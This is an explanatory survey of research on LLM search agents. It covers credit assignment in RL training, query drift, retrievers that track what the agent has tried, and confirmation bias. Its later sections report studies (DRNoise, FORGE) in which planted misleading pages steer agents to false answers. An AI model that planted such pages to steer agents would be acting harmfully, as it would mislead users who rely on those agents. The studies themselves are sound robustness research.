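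Everything the model wrote in one attempt gets the same advantage, so the reward doesn't show which query helped. Attempt B gets full credit for its unnecessary query about the organizing committee. Attempt C made the same good searches as A and then misread the results, but its queries get the same penalty as its answer. The shared first query is rewarded in two attempts and penalized in the other two. The method can still work because good queries lead to correct answers more often than bad ones do, and the difference adds up over thousands of questions. But the signal is noisy, and it disappears when all the attempts succeed or all fail, because every reward then equals the mean. The reward also treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

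Search-R1's default algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), replaces the group comparison with a second network that estimates, at each point in a trajectory, how much reward is to come. Different parts of the trajectory can therefore get different advantages, but these rest on estimates, and the only actual feedback comes from the final answer. In Jin's experiments, GRPO learned faster but eventually became unstable, while PPO stayed stable. Neither was consistently more accurate.

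A trajectory contains both text the model wrote and text the search engine returned. Training on both would push the model to imitate the retrieved passages, so Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved text from the training objective. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this change raised average exact match over seven test sets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

On the same seven sets, single-shot retrieval averaged 30.4% and IRCoT 23.9%, both using a model of the same size without Search-R1's training. Better queries probably explain only part of Search-R1's lead. It beat single-shot retrieval by an average of 16.1 points on the four multi-hop sets, but also by 8.3 points on the three sets where one search is often enough. Training on exact match also teaches a model to read passages and to phrase short answers like the reference answers, which helps on both kinds of question.

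### Scoring individual steps

Newer methods try to identify which step affected the outcome. *R²-Searcher* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) branches trajectories into a tree and rewards individual steps as well as the outcome.

Branching helps because it compares different choices made from the same history. Suppose that during training, after the first Norwick search, the model tries two second queries, one about Hollman and one about the organizing committee, and continues four times from each. If three of the Hollman branches end in the right answer and only one of the committee branches does, the first search can't explain the difference, because all eight branches share it. The second query probably explains it, though with so few attempts the difference could also be luck. More branches would reduce the noise but require more computation.

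R²-Searcher also makes the agent explain each new query. After a search, the agent divides its query into parts, such as people, actions and dates, and writes down what the documents say about each. It then puts the search into one of three categories, each with its own next step:

- **Sufficient:** the results contain every fact the query needed, so the agent answers.
- **Insufficient:** they contain some of the facts, so the agent searches for the rest.
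- **Mismatched:** they contain none of them, so the agent works out why and adds a constraint to the query.

For example, when a search about a top album doesn't identify the artist, the agent adds "top pop artist" as a constraint. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on examples of this format and then apply the tree-based training. They report better answers than earlier search agents on seven multi-hop test sets. Those agents lack both the written analysis and the step rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the step rewards.

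### What agents do in practice

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied how agents search in real use, which benchmarks don't show. They analyzed 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research on such agents, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, nearly half of which contained only one query. About 90% of the rest had ten or fewer.

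For a sample of the longer sessions, a language model labeled each change between consecutive queries as narrowing, broadening, exploring (moving to another aspect of the same topic) or repeating. A second model checked 2,000 pairs and agreed with 95% of the labels. The table gives the share of each move by type of task, with a Norwick example of a query that could follow "organization founded by Dagny Hollman".

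| Move | Example of the next query | Fact-seeking | How-to | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | organization founded by Dagny Hollman in Harrowgate in 1951 | 21.1% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Broadening | Dagny Hollman | 9.1% | 10.1% | 7.9% |
| Exploring | Dagny Hollman career after the Halcyon Observatory | 36.1% | 39.0% | 47.6% |
| Repeating | organization that Dagny Hollman founded | 33.7% | 22.9% | 18.2% |

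Fact-seeking made up 88.6% of the labeled sessions. The reasoning category includes comparisons and multi-hop questions, so the Norwick question would belong there. Agents on reasoning tasks explored the most and repeated themselves the least.

Broadening was the rarest move in every category, and agents followed nearly half of their broader queries with a narrower one. In one session, an agent searched for Napoleon's campaigns and then narrowed the search to Italy in 1796. It later dropped the added details, which let it narrow the search again to a different branch of the topic, the Egyptian expedition.

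The high rate of repetition looks wasteful. Ning and colleagues measured the overlap between the results of consecutive queries as the number of documents both queries returned divided by the number either returned. The overlap was 78% for repeated queries, 23% for narrowing and 7% for exploring. DeepResearchGym uses embedding search on fixed snapshots of the web. A slightly reworded query has nearly the same vector as the original, so it returns nearly the same documents, and no new pages can appear between searches.

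Agents can get stuck in loops, retrying nearly the same query. In one fact-seeking session, an agent broadened its query once, narrowed it again, and then sent five nearly identical queries in a row. Across the fact-seeking sessions, repetition rose to 42.7% of moves by the ninth step. This may partly reflect which sessions last that long, since an agent that finds its answer early can stop. The logs also don't record whether the agents answered correctly, and some repeated queries may be deliberate checks or automatic retries by the software around the model.

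The logs also contain some evidence that agents take search terms from what they retrieve. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had already appeared in that session's results. The figure was 78% for narrowing, 70% for exploring and 21% for repeating. The figure for repeating is low partly because the formula assigns zero to a query with no new words. A match doesn't prove that the word came from the results, since the agent might have used it anyway.

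Agents varied the wording of their queries far more than their search settings. They changed the number of documents requested from one search to the next in only 1.4% of sessions, although an agent stuck in a loop could ask for 50 documents instead of 10.

### Retrievers that know what the agent has tried

Some of this repetition comes from the retriever. An ordinary retriever receives only the current query, so its top result can be a document the agent has already read. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 26,482 recorded runs of Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open search agent. On average, only 7.6 of the second search's ten results were new, and from the eighth search onward only 3.9 were. More than half of the documents the agent opened came back in a later search, and 44% of those reappearances ranked first.

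Their retriever, ITER, gets more context: the user's question, the agent's latest reasoning, the current query and all earlier queries. It also learns from different examples. Chen and colleagues ran the agent on 10,000 training questions with four retrievers and kept the runs that ended in a correct answer. For each search, they trained ITER to rank documents that the agent opened next and found useful above three other groups: documents that had been useful earlier, documents that the agent had opened and found unhelpful, and results that it never opened. The penalty was heaviest for documents that had been useful earlier, because they are relevant to the topic but add nothing when read again.

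Chen and colleagues tested ITER on InfoSeek-Eval, a set of 300 multi-hop questions similar to the training questions, and on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 harder questions from a different source. LRAT, an earlier retriever, also learned from agents' runs but receives only the current query. The table gives the share of questions that Tongyi-DeepResearch answered correctly with each retriever.

| Retriever | InfoSeek-Eval | BrowseComp-Plus |
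|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 77.3% | 31.1% |
| Embedding search, no extra training | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| LRAT | 72.0% | 43.7% |
| ITER, given only the current query | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| ITER, full input | 78.7% | 49.2% |

ITER also beat LRAT with five other agents on both test sets. The average relative gain across all six agents was 6.9% on InfoSeek-Eval and 15.4% on BrowseComp-Plus. But plain keyword search came within 1.4 points of ITER on InfoSeek-Eval, so the benefit of the extra training is clear only on the harder set, BrowseComp-Plus. A larger version of ITER was roughly level with AgentIR, a retriever that uses the agent's reasoning but not its earlier queries. The larger ITER scored higher in seven of twelve comparisons, and the two never differed by more than three points.

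The heavy penalty for already useful documents seems essential on BrowseComp-Plus. When Chen and colleagues left those examples out of training, accuracy there fell from 49.2% to 43.5%, about the same as LRAT. Leaving them out made almost no difference on InfoSeek-Eval. Adding the text of documents the agent had opened made retrieval worse, perhaps because the retriever looked for more documents like them.

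In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) focus on whether a passage leads to a correct answer. For each query an agent wrote, they collected 20 candidate passages and had a large model score how well each one answered the query, from 0 to 100. They then gave the agent one passage at a time and let it continue to a final answer. As in the tree-shaped training of R²-Searcher, every continuation started from the same history, so differences between them are evidence about the passage. A passage became a positive example only if it scored at least 60 and the agent went on to answer correctly. Liu and colleagues alternated between training the retriever and training the agent with it. Two rounds helped, but a third did not.

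Agentic-R averaged 45.0% exact match over seven test sets, compared with 41.8% for the next best retriever. The gain was about two points with two agents not used in its training. Agents also made about 10% fewer searches on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA with Agentic-R than with REPLUG, a retriever trained for single-shot use, so better results per search can reduce the number of searches needed.

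The two teams disagree about whether a retriever should receive the agent's earlier queries. Liu and colleagues found that earlier queries added noise and lowered accuracy, so Agentic-R gets only the user's question and the current query. Chen and colleagues found that adding earlier queries to the same two inputs raised accuracy by 1.3 points on InfoSeek-Eval and 1.5 on BrowseComp-Plus. The training examples may explain the difference. ITER learns to rank documents lower if they have already been useful, and earlier queries can help it identify those documents. Agentic-R has no such examples, so it may treat the old queries as more text to match. Its agent also makes at most five searches, while the agents in Chen's tests can take up to 50 actions and have far more opportunity to search for the same information again.

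## Keeping the search on the question

An agent bases each new query on earlier results, so one off-topic document can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. In query drift, successive queries move away from the question or drop one of its conditions. Search systems that predate language models had the same problem because they also used their first results to improve the next query.

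### How one document moves a query

In 1965 Joseph Rocchio published a method for improving a query with feedback. The user marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the system moves the query's vector toward the first group and away from the second. If q₀ is the original query, the new query is

q₁ = α·q₀ + β·(average of the relevant documents) − γ·(average of the irrelevant documents)

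The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts, and common values are 1, 0.75 and 0.15. Since few users mark results, many systems assume that the top few documents are relevant and leave out the last term. This shortcut, called pseudo-relevance feedback, helps on average, but Otero and Parapar (2026) warn in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* that the query can still drift when the first results include off-topic material. If someone searches for copper mines and the top results all cover Chile, the next query will lean toward Chile.

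As an example with invented word counts, suppose the top two results for the query "founded by Dagny Hollman" are Hollman's biography and a history of the Halcyon Observatory, where she used to work. The system treats both as relevant.

| Text | "Hollman" | "founded" | "observatory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hollman's biography | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| History of the observatory | 1 | 1 | 7 |
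| Average of the two documents | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| New query (original + 0.75 × average) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

"Observatory" wasn't in the original query, but it now has the largest weight. A document's score is the sum of its word counts, each multiplied by the query's weight for that word. Suppose the founding record of Cobalt Laboratories, which has the answer, has counts of 1, 2 and 0, and a page about the observatory's own founding has 0, 1 and 3. The founding record ranks first under the original query, by 3 to 1, but falls behind under the new one, by 7.5 to 11.5. If the system had used only the biography, the record would have stayed ahead, by 9.75 to 5.5.

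When a language model writes a query, it takes words and ideas from whatever it has just read, although it doesn't average vectors as Rocchio's formula does. It also lacks the safeguard of the formula's α·q₀ term, which keeps the original query in every new one, so the model's query may contain nothing from the user's question.

### Three forms of drift

*BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of drift in search agents. In wrong-anchor drift, the agent follows the wrong person or thing. In constraint drift, it drops one of the question's conditions. In local-topic drift, it settles on a related topic and stops working toward the answer.

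They illustrate all three with a question about Albert Einstein. A similar question would be "In which city did the winner of the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, honored for his work on the photoelectric effect, go to university?" The answer is Zurich. These invented searches each go wrong in a different way:

| Form | Queries in order | Where the search ends |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong anchor | photoelectric effect Nobel physicist; Philipp Lenard; Philipp Lenard university | Heidelberg, where Lenard took his doctorate. He also studied the effect, but won the 1905 prize. |
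| Dropped condition | 1921 Nobel Prize photoelectric effect; Nobel Prize physicist university; Niels Bohr university | Copenhagen. Bohr won the 1922 prize, for work on atoms. |
| Nearby topic | 1921 Nobel Prize photoelectric effect; history of the photoelectric effect; Heinrich Hertz 1887 experiment | Plenty about the effect, but nothing about where Einstein studied |

Drift is hard to detect from the latest step alone because each query is a reasonable follow-up to the one before. Detecting it requires comparing the latest query with the original question.

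Niu and colleagues also give cases from an agent that had learned by imitating complete searches. One question asked for a video game released between 2001 and 2007, with further conditions on the developer and publisher. The agent dropped the dates and answered *It Takes Two*, which came out in 2021. Another question asked for a surviving spouse who had founded a charitable foundation. The agent introduced a celebrity without evidence and answered Jeff Bezos instead of Trudy Bronner. A third question was about an insect connected with a dormant volcano. The agent got sidetracked by stick insects, but the correct answer was the mosquito.

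### Training an agent to return to the question

BOUND trains a small model, the student, to correct these errors with help from a larger one, the teacher. Before judging one of the student's decisions, the teacher writes a brief with five fields. For the search that went off toward Lenard, the brief might be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Original search target | The city where a certain physicist went to university |
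| Key constraints | Won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics; honored for work on the photoelectric effect |
| Confirmed evidence | Lenard studied the effect and won the 1905 prize |
| Missing information | Who won the 1921 prize, and where that person studied |
| Drift status | Drifted: the search is following Lenard |

The first two fields come from the question and should stay the same throughout the search, while the other three change as evidence comes in. Without the brief, the teacher would see the same misleading history as the student and could make the same mistake.

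The training has four steps:

1. The student attempts a question, and the system records the history before each decision.
2. The teacher writes a brief for each of these points and judges what the student did next. It doesn't see what the student's search returned, so it can't judge with hindsight.
3. If the final answer was wrong and a decision contained a specific error, the teacher writes a better decision. If the final answer was right, the teacher instead writes an unnecessary extra search to contrast with the student's answer.
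4. The student learns to prefer the better decision in each pair.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on such pairs. Let s be the history, y⁺ the better decision and y⁻ the worse one. Let π be the probability that the student gives a decision, and π₀ the probability before training. DPO minimizes

−log σ( c·[ log(π(y⁺|s) / π₀(y⁺|s)) − log(π(y⁻|s) / π₀(y⁻|s)) ] )

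where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is a constant, here 0.1. The value falls as the better decision becomes more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. Both decisions follow the same history, so unlike Search-R1's reward for the final answer, this method targets a single step.

Niu and colleagues built 2,424 pairs from 983 questions. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It doesn't need the brief or the teacher after training. They tested it on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, and on the harder BrowseComp-Plus.

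| Training | Bamboogle, exact match | BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 14.9% |
| Imitating the teacher's complete searches | 36.8% | 24.8% |
| BOUND, but the teacher has no brief | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| BOUND | 42.4% | 29.6% |

The brief seems essential. Without it, the preference training did no better than imitation on Bamboogle and worse on BrowseComp-Plus. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher instead, the brief still helped, but by 4.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus rather than 8.4. The method also improved a newer, stronger student, from 37.4% to 44.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, though the gain was smaller.

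When the BOUND agent changes direction, the system also removes the passages from its previous search. This is like dropping the observatory's history from the average in Rocchio's formula. When the system kept those passages, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 29.6% to 26.0%.

These scores measure correct answers rather than drift. Some of the training pairs teach the student when to answer, so part of the gain may come from stopping the search at a better time. In a check of 50 briefs, the target and constraints were right every time, and the missing information and drift status were each right in 47. The brief made the teacher more cautious about reporting drift. Among the 37 searches that were on track, the teacher raised one false alarm with the brief and four without it. Among the 13 that were drifting or at risk, it missed two with the brief and one without it.

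A second model can also watch for drift while the agent is searching. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose first search identified the actress it needed, but which then spent three more searches on the same film instead of moving on to her. At each step, the paper's steering model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about whether to intervene, and it works out a correction only if the answer is yes.

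Steering raised average F1 across seven test sets from 42.7 to 49.4, with about one intervention per question. With similar training, the same supervising model raised F1 by about three points when it planned the search in advance and about two when it checked the answer afterward. Without training, steering raised F1 by only 1.8 points. Intervening as often as possible increased the gain to 17.1 points, but the supervisor was a stronger model than the agent, so with that many interventions it may have been doing much of the agent's work.

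### Searching with the original question too

A simpler remedy is to run the user's own question as a query alongside the agent's. Lin, Su and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fishing for Answers*, on 1,000 questions about more than 40,000 government documents. One user, who had left a company three years earlier, asked whether they could still recover housing fund contributions. The agent searched for the time limits on housing fund withdrawals, and then for the conditions under which employees who resign can withdraw money. Neither query was about recovering contributions from a former employer.

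Lin and colleagues' agent could search up to five times, with five passages per search. They added two modules to it. Fallback search runs the user's exact question alongside the agent's first query, and chunk delete lets the agent remove passages it judges irrelevant. A model graded the answers from 0 to 100. The table's four levels run from simple lookups at level 1 to questions at level 4 that require reasoning both to find the evidence and to use it. Level 3 questions also require reasoning to find the evidence.

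| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 89.5 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| Agent | 86.5 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Agent with fallback search | 90.0 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Agent with fallback search and chunk delete | 91.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 |

The basic agent did worse than a single search on the two easier levels. The user's wording was already a good query for those questions, so rewriting it could only make it worse. Fallback search more than made up the loss. It plays the same role as α·q₀ in Rocchio's formula, but only in the first round, so it can't prevent drift that starts later.

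Chunk delete helped most on the harder questions. Lin and colleagues explain this with a second problem they call "retrieval laziness," in which an agent becomes less likely to search again as it retrieves more text. To test this, they gave the model too little evidence to answer the question and padded it with irrelevant passages. The model searched again in 95% of cases when the text was 3,000 tokens long, 90% at 6,000, 50% at 9,000 and 25% at 12,000. The same evidence was missing each time, so the padding seems to have made the gap harder to notice or the context look more complete.

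An agent that can delete passages may delete ones it needs, as happened when Lin and colleagues made the first search return far more text. For one question that depended on the year of the first Dounan flower exhibition in Kunming, the agent deleted nine of its ten passages, including the one that gave the year, and answered incorrectly. Every version that combined a large first search with later rounds scored below the original agent. A single large search with a filter for details such as dates and places did about as well as the full agent, averaging 91.0 against 90.0.

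### What to fix and what to recheck

An obvious remedy for agents that drift from the right person or thing is to make them keep the first one they identify. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested this on agents that carry out office tasks rather than answer questions. In one task, a calendar holds four meetings named "Weekly Sync". The user asks for the customer-facing one, then says "reschedule that meeting" and "cancel it". The agent has to act on the same meeting each time, although the user never repeats "customer-facing".

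Across eight models, agents acted on the wrong item about 8% of the time in the first two scored steps and 28% in the third. Only some of the tasks had a third scored step, but within those tasks the error rate still rose from 3% to 28%, so harder tasks don't fully explain the increase. An "entity lock", which makes the agent reuse its first choice, kept the rate below 9%.

A lock also preserves mistakes. Suresh Babu and Indukuri planted a wrong choice at the start of 1,280 runs and counted the wrong actions that followed:

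| Safeguard | Wrong actions | Unnecessary requests for clarification | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Entity lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| Second check by a small model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions because it stopped agents from correcting the planted error when they reread the request. Part of this result follows from the design, since the lock was initially set to the wrong item. But the effect varied by model, from 1.8 times as many wrong actions for Amazon's Nova Micro to 8.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5.

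The second check worked much better. Before each action, a small model read the user's original description and the list of candidates, without the agent's history, and picked the item again. This cut wrong actions by 79%, but agents asked for clarification nearly three times as often and completed slightly fewer tasks. Fewer wrong actions may justify this for an agent that cancels meetings or emails customers. The tasks were short and artificial, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such errors happen in real offices.

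Search agents face the same choice. An agent that reconsiders everything at each step can drift from the question, while one that fixes its early conclusions can get stuck with a mistake, as S2G-RAG did when it settled on Nelsonville too early.

An agent can keep its search on the question by treating what the user said differently from what it inferred. In the Einstein example, the 1921 prize and the photoelectric effect come from the question, so they should stay fixed. Lenard is the agent's guess, so it should check him against those conditions before building more queries on his name. BOUND's brief makes this distinction, although a wrong "confirmed" fact could still mislead the agent at the next step.

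### One misleading page

Sometimes the search stays on topic, but a document gives a false answer. *DRNoise* tests this with 100 tasks, each in two versions. In the clean version, two separate sets of records lead to the same correct answer, but no single record states it. The noisy version keeps those records and adds one ordinary-looking document that states a false answer directly.

One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on March 31, 2024, and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can find the answer, Brindle Components, by combining certificate dates, delivery times and supplier codes. The added document, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication instead.

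The last column below gives the share of tasks where a model switched to the planted answer, counting only tasks it got right in the clean version.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
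| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Adding one document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 points for the four models that did well on the clean version. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell less only because it was already low on the clean version. The accuracy of a different agent program using GPT-5.4 also fell, from 70% to 22%, so the problem isn't limited to one design.

The false document doesn't need to look official to mislead the model. In a single set of runs with GPT-5.4, the trade review made the model switch on 84.0% of the tasks it had solved. The rate was about the same, 82.7%, when the same claim was presented as an official audit report, and fell to 54.3% when it was presented as a hedged, anonymous forum post.

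The test is deliberately hard because it states the false answer outright but makes agents piece together the true one. When *DRNoise* replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with noise rose from 12% to 63%. True answers are often stated directly on the real web, so noise would probably lower accuracy less there.

### Whether more searching helps

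More searching could find the records that refute a false claim, or more pages that repeat it. In *DRNoise*, agents seem to have stopped too early. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task in the clean version and 4.5 in the noisy one. The share of runs that retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%, although every noisy run retrieved at least one true record.

Given every relevant record at once, without having to search, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the false document. When it did have to search, telling it to verify its answer and keep searching raised its accuracy with the false document present from 12% to 28%. A more specific instruction, to check any summary against the underlying records, raised it to 67%. That instruction nearly described the trap, so the 67% reflects what the model can do when warned rather than what it would do in ordinary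 use.

*DRNoise* also gives a mathematical reason why a larger search budget may not be enough. Suppose an agent has read a false claim and must make m steps of progress to find evidence that refutes it. Before each search, it stops with probability at most s. If it continues, the search makes progress with probability at least p. Each step is then a race between progress and stopping. With no limit on the number of searches, the chance of finding the refutation before stopping is at least

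[ (1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p) ]^m

Take m = 3, s = 0.2 and p = 0.5. The fraction is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and its cube is about 0.30. Even if the agent always rejects the claim once it finds the refutation, the risk of giving the false answer can be as high as 70%. The table shows how this upper limit changes:

| Change | Highest possible risk of the false answer |
|---|---|
| At most 5 searches | 80% |
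| At most 10 searches | 71% |
| No limit on searches | 70% |
| No limit, and better queries (p = 1) | 49% |
| No limit, and less early stopping (s = 0.05) | 26% |

Going beyond ten searches barely helps here, because an agent that has already stopped can't use the rest of its budget. The values are invented, and the formula gives a worst case rather than a prediction. It also assumes that the agent uses the refutation once it finds it. In two of three runs that *DRNoise* examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved evidence against it, which more searching wouldn't have fixed.

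Searching deeper may not help when several planted pages support the same story. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied planted pages in offline copies of deep research agents. They measured contamination as the share of a report's claims that matched the planted story, weighting claims about causes and interpretation more heavily. Contamination stayed between 13% and 16% at research depths from one to four levels. In deeper runs, though, the planted story appeared less as an obvious slant and more as plain statements of fact, which makes it harder for a reader to spot.

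The planted pages raised contamination mostly by changing the follow-up questions. When Pan and colleagues kept the questions from a lightly contaminated run and added more planted pages, contamination stayed at 14.1%. When they kept the number of planted pages low but used the questions from a heavily contaminated run, it rose to 22.8%. With both changes, it reached 29.5%.

Whether another search helps therefore depends on the query. If an agent has read a false claim that Orison Fabrication met both conditions, a query for Orison's delivery records could expose the error, while a query for articles about Orison's success would probably return more pages that agree with it. *DRNoise* makes contrary evidence easier to find, since each task has one false page and two full sets of true records. Agents can also stick with an early guess or a dead end when no false page has been planted. A limit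 on repeated queries wouldn't prevent that, because each query can be new and still follow the wrong lead.

Pan and colleagues' defense is to show the model the user's original question every time it writes follow-up questions. On ten test questions, this cut contamination from 38.5% to 18.3%, a larger reduction than rewording the queries or retrieving extra pages achieved. It also raised the report quality score from 0.50 to 0.62, perhaps because the reports stayed closer to the user's question. The planted pages can still appear in the results, and a page that closely matches the original question could get past this defense.

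## Testing a first answer against opposing evidence

After a search or two, an agent often has a candidate answer. It can use its remaining searches to test that answer or to collect more text that supports it. Collecting only supporting text is a form of confirmation bias, which *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief or hypothesis. People usually do this without noticing, even when they have no stake in the answer.

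The bias can enter a search at three points. The agent can write a query that favors the candidate, open only the results that agree with it, or read an opposing document and keep the candidate anyway. The wrong answer looks the same in each case, so finding the cause requires a record of the search.

### Tests that can fail

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule. They had to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. If a student guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12, the answer is yes, as it is for every other set that fits the guess. The answer is also yes for 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, so trying that set shows the student that the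 guess is wrong.

Only six students announced the right rule on their first attempt. On average, they had tried 1.79 sets that conflicted with their own ideas for each set that agreed. The ratio was 0.24 for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong.

A test that agrees with the guess can still be useful if it could come out the other way. Nickerson expresses this as a likelihood ratio:

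P(D | H) / P(D | not H)

Here H is the candidate answer and D is what the search finds. If the ratio is close to 1, the finding is almost no evidence for or against the candidate. Suppose an agent suspects that the curator of the Norwick Trials founded Meridian Analytics. The probability of finding a page that links the company to the trials might be 0.9 if the guess is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, a ratio of about 1.1. For a founding record that names the curator, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.02, a ratio of 40. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the agent should look up the company's founder before reading more about its links to the trials.

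In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Wason's task to 11 language models, counting a model as two if it was run both with and without written reasoning. Every model proposed more agreeing sets than conflicting ones, and the ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. With the first, the model proposes a test that is the opposite of its last one in some respect. With the second, it tracks both the rule and its complement. The six models with written reasoning found the rule in 42% of games without these prompts and in 56% with them, averaged over the two. The other five found it in 19% of games without the prompts, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

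One-sided testing was only part of the problem. Turning on written reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The puzzle is also easier to test than a real question, because each proposed set gets a reliable yes or no. A search for opposing evidence may find nothing either because none exists or because the query was poor.

### Three starting points that mislead a search

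Xiao and Yu tested agents that do have to search. They gave ten models 1,000 fictional collections of 19 to 29 short documents, including the Norwick one. Each comparison kept the question and documents the same and changed one starting condition: the order of the first results, a record of earlier work, or a guess from the user. The table shows the harm from each, in percentage points.

| Model | Wrong document first: more wrong answers | Dead-end history: fewer changes of strategy | Wrong guess from the user: lower accuracy |
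|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | None detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | None detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | None detected |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | None detected | 21.5 |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses to give reliable results on the effects of order or user guesses, and its safety filter blocked the made-up histories. No model in the table resisted all three influences (order, user guesses and made-up histories), and a model's result on one test does not reliably predict its results on the others. For example, Opus 5 ignored the user's wrong guess, but the order of results still affected it.

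**Result order.** Psychologists call the influence of a first piece of information "anchoring". One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first results page always contains a document naming Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, another naming Maren Morrow, and an unrelated one. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of the Ashdown and Morrow documents.

The agent could use its tools only three times, enough to run one search and read two documents. That could leave it with one source for each name, so order may have worked as a tiebreaker. When Xiao and Yu instead put all five documents in the prompt, three supporting Ashdown and two supporting Morrow, they detected an order effect only for Qwen3-Next, of 7.5 points. But a model that has all five documents can also count how many support each name, so the comparison doesn't show that searching itself makes a model more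 sensitive to order.

Models also failed at different points. When Morrow came first, Opus 5 opened the Ashdown document in only 58 of 200 trials. It never answered Morrow in those trials, and all its wrong answers came from the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 opened the document in 181 trials and still answered Morrow in 66% of them. GLM-5's figure is low mostly because the model declined to choose in 89% of all trials.

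Xiao and Yu tested whether past work keeps an agent on a bad path. They filled the agent's history with ten searches along the Norwick dead end, from the organizing committee to Meridian Analytics, then gave it 12 more tool uses. They counted a change of strategy if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the route to the answer.

Qwen3-Next changed strategy in every trial without a history, in 87% of trials after an equally long history about unrelated documents, and in 23.5% after the dead end. The longer context therefore accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the content of the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. The other models still changed strategy in more than 80% of trials.

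Describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so the agents seem to have followed the topic in their context rather than protected their own effort. Sunk cost, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already put into it, may therefore be the wrong explanation. In a further test, the search tool steered agents into the dead end through their own first five searches. Qwen3-Next's bigger problem in that test was stopping too early. It made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 trials, but changed strategy in 24 of those.

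### Where a wrong guess from the user does damage

The third test asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Firsthand records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, but later documents credit Maren Corvane. In some trials the user adds that they believe it was Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The agent can search or open documents up to eight times in total.

The next table tracks the evidence for the right answer through the search. Each cell gives the rate without a guess, then the rate with the wrong guess. The last column includes only trials where the agent opened that evidence.

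| Model | Evidence appeared in the results | Agent opened it | Agent still gave the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
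| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |

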